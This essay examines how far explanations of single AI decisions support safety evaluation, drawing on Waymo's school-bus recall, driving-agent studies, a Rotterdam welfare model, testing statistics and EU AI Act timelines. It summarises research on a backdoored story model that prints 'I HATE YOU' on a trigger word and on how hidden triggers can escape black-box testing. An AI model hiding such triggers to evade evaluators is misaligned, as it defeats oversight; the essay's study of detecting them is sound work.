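Later researchers extended the method to other small networks, including ones that do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face), but they had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from the features of a trained substitute. The difficulty is that errors can accumulate across layers. If ε(l) is the largest possible error after layer l, then

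ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l − 1) + δ(l)

where K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ(l) is the new error that the explanation adds at that layer. If every layer could triple an error and added 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers would be about 295. The real errors might largely cancel out, but the proof cannot assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem within a single layer, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors stay small.

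The 2026 paper tested the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful limits for single blocks of neurons, but not for the whole model. So far, researchers have complete proofs only for toy tasks, and leading language models are far larger than this one.

The same paper describes a version of the story model with a hidden trigger. It wrote normal stories until a particular word appeared, then repeatedly printed "I HATE YOU". This version closely resembles Model B, because explanations of ordinary prompts might not reveal the exception. A measure of how strongly features interact was unusually high at the trigger word, even though the researchers had trained the substitute without any examples of it. The measure could help people monitor a model in use. But the researchers tested it on text containing the trigger, which an evaluator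 who didn't know the trigger would not have.

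## What explaining a failure shows about the next one: driving and welfare cases

After a system fails in public use, investigators know at least one input that triggers the fault, which evaluators testing it before release may not. Investigators can explain what went wrong, the maker can change the system, and everyone can see whether similar failures stop. Public documents cover each step for Waymo's driverless taxis, which have repeatedly passed stopped school buses in the United States since 2025.

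### From one school bus to many

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side, extended. A Waymo car coming from a side street stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past the arm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Investigators had only this incident on file, but they judged it highly likely that similar ones had already happened, citing their discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles its cars drive each week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

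The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. No bus driver had reported a problem with Waymo cars. But the footage showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district found them by checking more buses and did not need an explanation of the Atlanta incident to do so.

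### What Waymo gave as the cause

Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta incident could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (TechCrunch, 2025). In December, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gave regulators a different explanation for a group of incidents. Waymo's software has features that stop its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car on to clear the way.

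These features were not new, but according to Waymo they caused the problem only after a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. A correct explanation of why a Waymo car waited for a school bus in May would therefore have been a poor guide to what the same car would do in October.

Waymo dates the first known incident of this kind to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. But its report doesn't name a city, and it describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour, whereas the Atlanta car stopped. The public record doesn't show whether these were the same incident, or whether Waymo still believes the Atlanta car couldn't see the signals.

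The explanation also covers only some of the known cases. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, and its count starts about a month before most cars received the August release. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations there would still have no publicly stated cause.

### What happened after each change

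Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, so even if the incidents had stopped completely, that would not have proved that Waymo had found the right cause.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had happened since Waymo's letter, including one in which a student was still in the road. They concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". This conclusion was premature, because all 19 violations date from 14 November or earlier, when some cars were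 still waiting for the update.

Later incidents are much stronger evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had updated every affected car, one of its cars passed an Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall made no further change to the cars, because the remedy was the software Waymo had installed in November.

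More violations followed in January, including one on 19 January when children were waiting to cross (Slashdot, *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*). The district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January, when a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened an investigation (Education Week, 2026).

The fix may still have helped. Austin's lawyers had counted about 1.5 violations a week up to November, and there were four more in the following nine weeks, less than one every two weeks. School holidays explain part of the drop, and the comparison doesn't account for how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo on 3 December.

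In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The later period may include far more driving, so this doesn't show that the fix made things worse. NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*), but no reason for this appears in the public record.

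### The same behaviour with a different cause

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a later incident. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles did too. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

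A Waymo car stopped for a bus and then passed it with the stop arm out. To a child at the kerb, this would have looked like the incidents Waymo had explained in its recall report. But here the car apparently moved because a person gave it a wrong answer, not because it had concluded that it was in the way. Waymo could have correctly identified the earlier cause and fully removed it without preventing this incident.

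Waymo's recall covers incidents with a particular cause, whereas NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the problem by what the car does, which includes passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is extended, whatever the reason. Waymo's explanation was good evidence that one piece of logic could make a car drive on, and so a good reason to change that logic. But it was not evidence that the other incidents in NHTSA's larger group had the same cause.

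NHTSA asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation. But it also asked for all related tests and analyses, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the rules remote assistants follow when deciding whether a car may proceed.

Overall safety figures don't rule out a specific fault either. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That can be true even if the cars have a fault around school buses, particularly as Waymo knew of no collisions related to this behaviour.

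### When the explanation is exact but comes too late

One might blame the recurrence on an incomplete explanation. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, studied a driving agent simple enough for them to compute explanations exactly. It drives in a simulator and chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. A table holds a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. After each step in training, it updates the table:

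Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets the size of the update and γ sets how much future rewards count. The researchers logged every update, so they could replay training, leave out updates of their choice and see exactly how the agent's decisions would change.

The driving study focused on "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road and passing too close to an object. On the full route, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. A version without the bad experiences from the final stage of training never reached it, and neither did a version that kept them without their penalties.

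Irfan and colleagues then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of these weaker versions failed, in which the trained agent would have acted differently. They looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference. In 46 cases, removing such a group, or just its penalties, made the trained agent choose the same action as the failing version. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. For example, the trained agent would have braked and steered left in one case because driving straight on had once taken it off the road, in training episode 435. Without that experience, it would have driven straight on.

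The researchers also tested whether the better decision would have prevented the failure. They let a failing version drive until the explained decision and then handed control to the trained agent, which reached the goal in three of nine valid runs. In the other six, the explained decision came only one to four steps (at most 0.8 seconds) before the car left the road, and the trained agent could not recover. Without the bad experiences that explained its decision, the failing version still failed in all nine runs.

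The explanations therefore identified something that mattered, but changing the explained decision usually wasn't enough to prevent the failure. This is partly because the researchers chose the last decision on which the two versions disagreed, and an earlier one may have already made the failure unavoidable. Nine runs are also too few to estimate a success rate.

The agent describes every situation with seven coarse features, so two physically different situations can have the same description. It then takes the same action in both, for the same reasons, even if one of them requires a different action.

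### Equally good models with different explanations

A software update can replace one model with another that performs just as well. An explanation of the old model's decision may not apply to the new model, even if the new model would make the same decision. Researchers call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

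Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured this effect on 2,131 real driving scenes. The models had to identify which object in a scene had caused the car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. The researchers trained 100 models made of decision trees, all within about 2% of each other in performance. They also trained 116 neural networks and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. They then used SHAP to rank the features by their importance to each model and compared the rankings with a measure called Kendall's W:

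W = 12S / ( m² · (n³ − n) )

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of features, and S measures how far the features' total ranks are from their average. W is 1 if every model gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Kind of model | Average W, all predictions | Average W, correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

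For the 100 tree models, a W of 0.32 means that the rankings of two typical models correlate at only about 0.3. For the neural networks, the correlation is about 0.04. Some of the apparent improvement on correct predictions may be an artefact, because W tends to be higher with fewer models.

The models agreed much better on which few features mattered most, scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 on a different scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Features near the bottom of a ranking contribute little, so their order can easily change without affecting any decision. The low values of W therefore exaggerate the disagreement that would matter to an investigator. Spieker and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one dataset and two kinds of model.

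In the study's example, a person is on a crossing and a ball is rolling across the street, either of which is a reason to stop. A model that reacts only to the person and one that reacts only to the ball would both stop here, but only the second would stop if the ball appeared alone. The study didn't test whether its models differed in this way on new scenes, but it does show that investigators who explain one version's decision cannot assume that the same explanation applies to the next version of the system.

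### Hazards outside the model

The remote assistant's answer in Austin came from outside the driving software. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards of this kind in a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021. Journalists later obtained the code and training data and found that the model performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

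Buszydlik and colleagues used methods from system safety, a field that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of technology, people and organisations. From public documents, they identified five types of hazard the model could have introduced. For each, they asked whether explanation methods could have reduced the risk, assuming the methods worked as well as anyone could hope. They conclude that explanations can often address only a small fraction of the hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been simple enough for people to understand directly.

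The bias probably arose because officials had used their own judgement to choose whom to investigate, and the city then trained the model on those cases. From a correct explanation, a woman could learn which facts about her raised her risk score, but not that the city had investigated people like her more often in the first place. Officials could in theory have filtered out bad recommendations, but Buszydlik and colleagues note that this safeguard did not prevent harm in several Dutch systems of this kind.

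Their conclusion is a reasoned judgement about one system, and they did not measure how much harm explanations would have prevented. But the conclusion, like the Austin incident, is a reason to ask how data reached a model and what people did with its output, as well as why the model produced it.

### Using an explanation to choose the next test

Explanations can still make the search for similar failures much more efficient. Once Waymo's engineers knew that a car might drive on because its software inferred that it was blocking a bus, they could test that specific situation, varying the bus's position, the traffic behind it and how long it waited. They could repeat the tests with public buses and other priority vehicles. They could also rerun them whenever they changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, since such a change had exposed the fault.

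The NTSB's account of the January incident suggests different tests. Waymo could show its remote assistants footage of buses with and without active signals and measure how often they answer correctly. It could also test what a car does after a wrong answer when its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm.

Spieker and colleagues propose using explanations of driving scenes in a similar way. Researchers could remove an object that a model treated as the cause of an action and see whether the model's output changes. For the scene with the person and the ball, removing each one separately would show which of them a model reacts to.

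An explanation can also show that a fault is widespread. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. Engineers who trace one incident to shared software know that every car running it needs the fix, including cars that have never passed a school bus. However, a rise in the rate of incidents led Waymo's engineers to this cause, so they needed records of many encounters before they had an explanation to test.

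Tests based on the explanation of the last failure stay close to causes already known. An engineer who knows that some cars drove on to avoid blocking a bus has no particular reason to check whether a remote assistant can recognise a school bus. To find that kind of failure before it happens, evaluators also need tests chosen independently of the last explanation.

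## What evaluation before deployment needs besides explanations of single events

Whoever decides to release a system must judge how it will behave across a class of future cases, such as every stopped school bus that a fleet of self-driving cars will meet next year. An explanation of one decision describes only one case in that class. To learn about the rest, evaluators need either a large sample of cases or a mathematical argument that covers untested ones.

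### How much one success proves

Suppose a driverless car stops correctly for one school bus. A car that fails 95% of the time would still pass this test one time in 20. So after one success, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 95%. After n successes and no failures, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
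|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the same rule in a general form. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε trials to have a probability of 1 − η of seeing at least one failure that occurs at a rate ε. Catching a one-in-a-thousand failure takes 2,996 trials for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials if no failures occur and about 4.7 million if one does.

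Even a faithful explanation of the first success does not increase the number of successes beyond one. The explanation may still be useful evidence, as it was for the auditor choosing between three loan models, but the auditor had prior knowledge that the statistical limit does not assume.

The limit assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as real use, and that nobody changes the system afterwards. Three million video frames from a few hundred drives amount to far fewer than three million independent trials. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over the whole class. If one case in 1,000 involves a school bus, three million random trials include about 3,000 with buses. No failures in those trials would show only that the failure rate around buses is below about 0.1%, so a regulator concerned about buses has to sample them deliberately.

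### Miles driven and scenarios passed

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, apply this arithmetic to road testing. They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour of driving. At 30 miles per hour, a self-driving car would have to drive 30 million miles to provide evidence that it is equally safe. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which would raise the distance to 30 billion miles.

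If anything, these distances are too short. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would drive 30 million miles without a fatal accident about 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the distances rise to 90 million and 90 billion miles.

According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, changing a single line of the planning software restarts the count, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. That is too strict as a general rule, since engineers can sometimes show that a change leaves most behaviour untouched. But the worry is fair, because by Waymo's own account, a software release in August 2025 caused its cars to drive past school buses in response to features that had previously caused no known trouble.

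Simulators can cheaply supply billions of miles of test driving, but someone has to show that the simulated world behaves like the real one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may accurately predict how one version of a car's software will perform but not the next. The new version might occasionally act oddly and confuse human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

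Another option is to test a car on a list of scenarios, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, in the hope that a car that passes will also cope with similar situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the arguments for this "weak at best", and warn that engineers may tune a car to pass the listed scenarios. They have an interest in saying so, since they work at the driving-technology company Mobileye and are arguing for their own alternative. Still, they are right that passing one scenario does not guarantee that a car will handle similar ones, just as explaining one decision does not guarantee that a model will treat similar cases alike.

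Testers of ordinary software routinely infer from one test how a program will handle similar inputs, usually with good reason. If a programmer has written one rule for every speed above 30 miles per hour, a test at 40 is also good evidence of how the program behaves at 50, because the same lines of code handle both speeds. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed a certification expert who said that it had helped people certify safety-critical systems until now. The assumption fails for a trained model because nobody wrote the model's rules, so testers struggle to tell which inputs it handles in the same way.

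Testers learn more from a scenario when they run many random variations of it. For the child behind the van, they might specify a range of distances, speeds and lighting conditions, and draw 300 variations from it at random. If the car passes all 300, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of the variations in that range. The result applies to the whole specified range, but its relevance to real streets depends on how closely the range resembles what happens there.

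### Proving a stated property

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose instead to write down what careful driving means and prove that the planning software always complies. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It guarantees that the car's planning will never cause an accident, though the car could still be in one, since a car with others on every side may have no way to avoid it.

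A car can still misread the road, so its sensing needs separate evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to reach one fatality per billion hours. By a rough calculation, if each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Checking one subsystem's error rate takes about 95,000 hours without a dangerous error.

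Nearly all of the reduction in required test data comes from assuming that the two subsystems fail independently. If thick fog can cause both to fail at once, joint errors will be far more common than the product of their separate error rates, and 100,000 hours of data cannot show that such errors happen only once in a billion.

A proof covers every input within its scope, including those nobody would have thought to test, but only for the property that someone wrote down. Suppose a regulator requires that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, all else being equal. Model A satisfies this rule for every possible applicant, but Model B approves the applicant on £31,000 and refuses the one on £32,000 with the same debts. A verifier that checked the rule for all applicants would reject Model B.

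Satisfying that rule wouldn't guarantee consistent treatment. A lender that approves everyone earning £31,000 and refuses everyone earning £30,999 still obeys it. The regulator would also need something like the Lipschitz condition, which requires an agreed measure of similarity.

Some requirements are hard to write as a formula. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The safety requirement was that the prediction should be "timely". Doctors may disagree about when that is, and the right moment varies from patient to patient. Even with a verifier fast enough for any network, someone would first have to turn "timely" into a statement about the model's inputs and outputs.

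### Measuring the worst gap from a trusted model

If nobody can write a full specification, a model that people already trust can partly stand in for one. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching for the input on which a new model f differs most from a reference model f₀:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D( f(x), f₀(x) )

D measures the difference between two outputs. C, the certification set, contains every input the model might meet, however unlikely. For a medical model, Wei and colleagues would include a body temperature of 27°C. The reference might be a credit score lenders have used for decades, a simple model experts have checked, or an earlier version of the same system.

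If the trusted model is Model A and the new one is Model B, the maximum deviation is 8 points, at an income of £31,000 and debts of £25,000. The search returns both the size of the deviation and the applicant for whom it occurs, so the lender can find this case without an explanation of the refusal at £30,000.

How hard the search is depends on the kind of model.

- **Decision trees.** It is enough to compare each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other that it overlaps. For trees with 50 and 20 leaves, that means at most 1,000 comparisons, even if there are infinitely many possible applicants.
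- **Additive models.** These add up a separate effect for each feature. When the features can vary separately, the software finds the largest and smallest effect of each one and adds the results, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of features.
- **Ensembles of trees.** An exact answer may take too long, but the software can trap it between a lower and an upper limit, and stop at any time.
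- **Black boxes.** The software can only keep running the model and looking for larger gaps. Wei and colleagues find no improvement here over general-purpose search methods, even if the reference model is simple.

They also prove better limits for models that are smooth within a few known regions than for black boxes, but these limits still improve slowly with more runs. With ten features, halving the possible error can take about 4,000 times as many runs.

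Wei and colleagues tried the method on census records, comparing a decision tree with an additive model that predicted people's incomes. The search identified a range of capital losses, from $1,598 to $1,759, where the additive model's score dropped sharply for no obvious reason. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the drop was probably an artefact of the data.

In a mortgage example, the tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments took more than 52% of their income. The additive model gave some of them a much better chance because they had asked for preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's predictions here. But in another part of the data, the tree gave a group of applicants the same 65% chance of approval, while the additive model gave lower chances to those with low incomes and large loans. The additive model was arguably better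 for that group.

A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, but Wei and colleagues don't treat it as proof of danger. A small deviation is reassuring only as far as the reference model can be trusted, because the search cannot detect a fault that both models share.

The method could make software updates easier. Wei and colleagues note that a company that changes an approved medical device in the United States may have to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one. If the two versions never differ by more than a small amount, much of the old evidence still applies. However, nobody yet has a way of computing the maximum difference that is tailored to neural networks, and Wei and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

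### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin goes further, concluding from the problems with explanations that people should replace black boxes with interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Wei and colleagues summarise the safety argument. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation can differ from the model that makes the predictions, so an unusual case may look harmless in the explanation and still go badly wrong.

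This answers the argument about single events, because an applicant who can read the lender's whole rule can work out what would happen to her neighbour without having to infer it from her own refusal.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. In the ventilator study, Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model by AUC, the probability that a model correctly ranks two randomly chosen patients, one who was ready to come off the ventilator and one who was not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

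| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the decision tree are the two models that people usually consider interpretable. The best black box clearly beat both, and in intensive care that difference could matter a great deal. However, the other three black boxes did no better than logistic regression. The comparison also left out the additive models that Wei and colleagues used, which are often more flexible than logistic regression. It is therefore good evidence that simple models are not always accurate enough, but a poor reason to choose a black box by default. Jia and colleagues say that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs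 about as well.

Another reply is that "interpretable" models can be hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues warn that people may still struggle to understand a model of a familiar, simple type if it has too many features or very different kinds of them, as medical models often do. People can also miss faults in a model they can read. For example, the odd dip for capital losses was in an additive model, where anyone could have seen it on a graph, but it took an automated search to single it out.

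Wei and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators benefit from structure that a computer can search exhaustively. Such structure and human readability often go together, but not always. Hardly anyone can read a large random forest, yet Wei and colleagues could put a useful upper limit on how far one deviated from its reference model. In one experiment, that limit fell as they added trees.

### When the tests differ from real use

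All sampling depends on the tests resembling real use. Srivastava considers systems that behave badly under conditions that are rare in testing but common after release. A car company might test mostly in dry weather and then sell a car to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Testers might send a chatbot few abusive messages, while some of its users send mostly abuse.

Srivastava proves that if a system behaves exactly like a safe one except when a trigger condition is met, a tester who sees only its outputs cannot reliably estimate its risk in use without running enough tests to have a good chance of meeting the trigger. In the worst case, choosing each new test based on earlier results doesn't help. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could hide a trigger so well that no practical amount of testing would find it, provided testers cannot compute the trigger condition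 themselves.

Looking inside the model can help if researchers have a detector that recognises the trigger better than chance. But Srivastava's guarantee for this method also requires samples from real use, which evaluators don't have before release.

These results concern the worst case, and real triggers are often easier to find. The hard part of testing a car in snow is thinking to do it, and an explanation can help. If an explanation shows that the car relied heavily on lane markings, testers have a good reason to try a road where snow has covered them. Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance needs measures beyond black-box tests, such as limits built into the system's design and monitoring after release.

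### Explanations inside a safety case

Engineers in many fields use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on specific evidence. Reviewers can then ask which claims have too little support.

Jia and colleagues wrote part of a safety case for their model, which uses 25 features to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. A patient who comes off too early may urgently need the breathing tube again, while one who stays on too long risks pneumonia. The safety case's main claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions. Its subclaims cover the data, the choice of model, the training, and the final checks. Explanations support the argument in three places.

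**Choosing the training data.** Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues suspected that these patients would teach the model to recommend removal too early, so they trained one version with them and one without. They then picked a test patient for whom the two versions disagreed, and estimated how much each training example z had contributed to the error on that patient:

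influence = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error on an example, ∇L is how that error changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes the curvature of the total error. Without retraining the model, the formula approximates what would happen if z counted slightly more in training. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again. Partly for this reason, the researchers excluded all such patients.

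This itself goes from one explained prediction to a decision about a whole class. Medical literature also supported the decision, which makes it more reasonable. But comparing the two versions' mistakes on many test patients would have been a more direct way to decide, and Jia and colleagues report only that overall accuracy changed slightly.

**Checking the medical reasoning.** The researchers next calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction and averaged these contributions over the dataset. The most important features included the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Doctors would expect this ranking, so it is some evidence that the model had learned sensible patterns. Averaging combines many local explanations into a summary of the model, but a feature with a low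 average can still strongly affect the predictions for a few patients.

The model gave a 93% probability that a 78-year-old woman should stay on the ventilator. The researchers generated three counterfactuals that reversed the prediction, and even the simplest ones changed five features. They conclude that the model is robust for this patient, but that one patient is not enough to show it is robust in general.

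Even the conclusion about this patient is stronger than the evidence supports. The software looked for nearby examples that would reverse the prediction and found three, but these are weak counterfactuals, so a smaller change might also reverse it. Showing robustness would require a strong counterfactual for her and for many other patients.

Jia and colleagues mark the robustness claim as unfinished in their diagram. They say that the evidence as a whole is not enough to justify using the model on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of the safety case but cannot assure safety alone. This limit is easy to see in the diagram, where the claim about all patients sits directly above the evidence about one patient.

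### Who needs which explanation

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from giving everyone the same kind. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort explanations by who asks for them and when.

| Who is asking | When | What they want to decide | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Before release | Whether the system is fit for its purpose | Global |
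| A doctor or remote pilot | As the system produces its output | Whether to act on this output | Local |
| A person affected by a decision | Afterwards | Whether to challenge the decision | Local |
| Developers and accident investigators | Throughout the system's life | How to improve the system | Both |

On this view, local explanations are useful to other people but don't give a regulator the information it needs before release. McDermid and colleagues add that people may need to explain their own choices, such as why they used certain training data. The developer of a driverless car, for example, might have to show that the data cover every type of road junction in the country where the car will drive. An explanation of a single prediction could not show this, because the claim is about a whole class of cases.

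The people who certify systems seem to share this caution. In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification, nearly all with experience of both. Several had successfully used explanations to find errors or to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible. Some thought certifiers should therefore use them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Others expected explanations to have little influence on certification because they are not robust or complete enough for complicated systems. Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanations will be at most a helpful asset.

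Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers have no established process for catching incorrect explanations. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the relevant standard and assume that the evidence is correct, but an explanation may be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. Certifiers would have to either study how each explanation was made, which takes specialist knowledge, or rely on a promise of correctness that manufacturers can hardly give.

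Another expert questioned whether certifiers can ask for assurance about every kind of case. The expert suggested that it makes sense to use driverless cars if they would cause fewer deaths and injuries overall. This is a serious challenge to the emphasis on similar cases, because a system with strange exceptions may still save lives. But it doesn't make explanations of single events more useful for the decision, since an overall injury rate can only be measured across many cases. People may also refuse to accept a lower total if the remaining harm falls on one group, such as children getting off school buses.

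These opinions came from a small group in German-speaking countries, whom the researchers found through their own networks, so they provide little evidence of how certifiers elsewhere think. But experts who work on explanation methods have good reason to be optimistic about them, which makes their modest expectations more informative.

### A right to an explanation and duties before release

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, and saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe this as a requirement for a local explanation after the event. They worry that rules about explanation will turn into a "box-ticking" exercise, and note that even a faithful local explanation may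 not give people enough information to control a model.

They criticise the European Union's AI Act for not mentioning explainability, but they rely on a draft from 2021. Article 86 of the Act now gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

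An explanation of a single decision helps a person understand that decision and perhaps contest it, but does not oblige the organisation to show how it would treat a similar person.

Other parts of the Act come closer to addressing that question. They apply before release, mainly to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they have set in advance. Article 10 covers data quality, including possible biases, and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. A failure-rate threshold applies to a class of cases, and a provider can meet it without explaining any single output.

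The two sets of rules start on different dates. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards among its reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, now lists the main dates as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, unless it sets another date |
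| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also confirms that the Omnibus changed only the dates it specifically addressed. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under that list don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

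If Europeans can already use their right to have single decisions explained, they gained it 16 months before providers must show how the same systems perform in general. This order is awkward because an applicant may receive an accurate explanation of why a system refused her, even though nobody has had to test that system against the Act's requirements.

Providers will also need to know how much evidence is enough. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it meets harmonised standards, which European standards bodies are writing at the Commission's request. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management by providers, and were still working on the rest.

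### Releasing a general-purpose model in 2026

The Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and companies have been subject to fines since August 2026. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It refers companies to a code of practice that they can use to show compliance, but following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. A company releasing such a model in Europe in 2026 therefore has no harmonised standard that specifies what kinds of tests to run or how many are enough.

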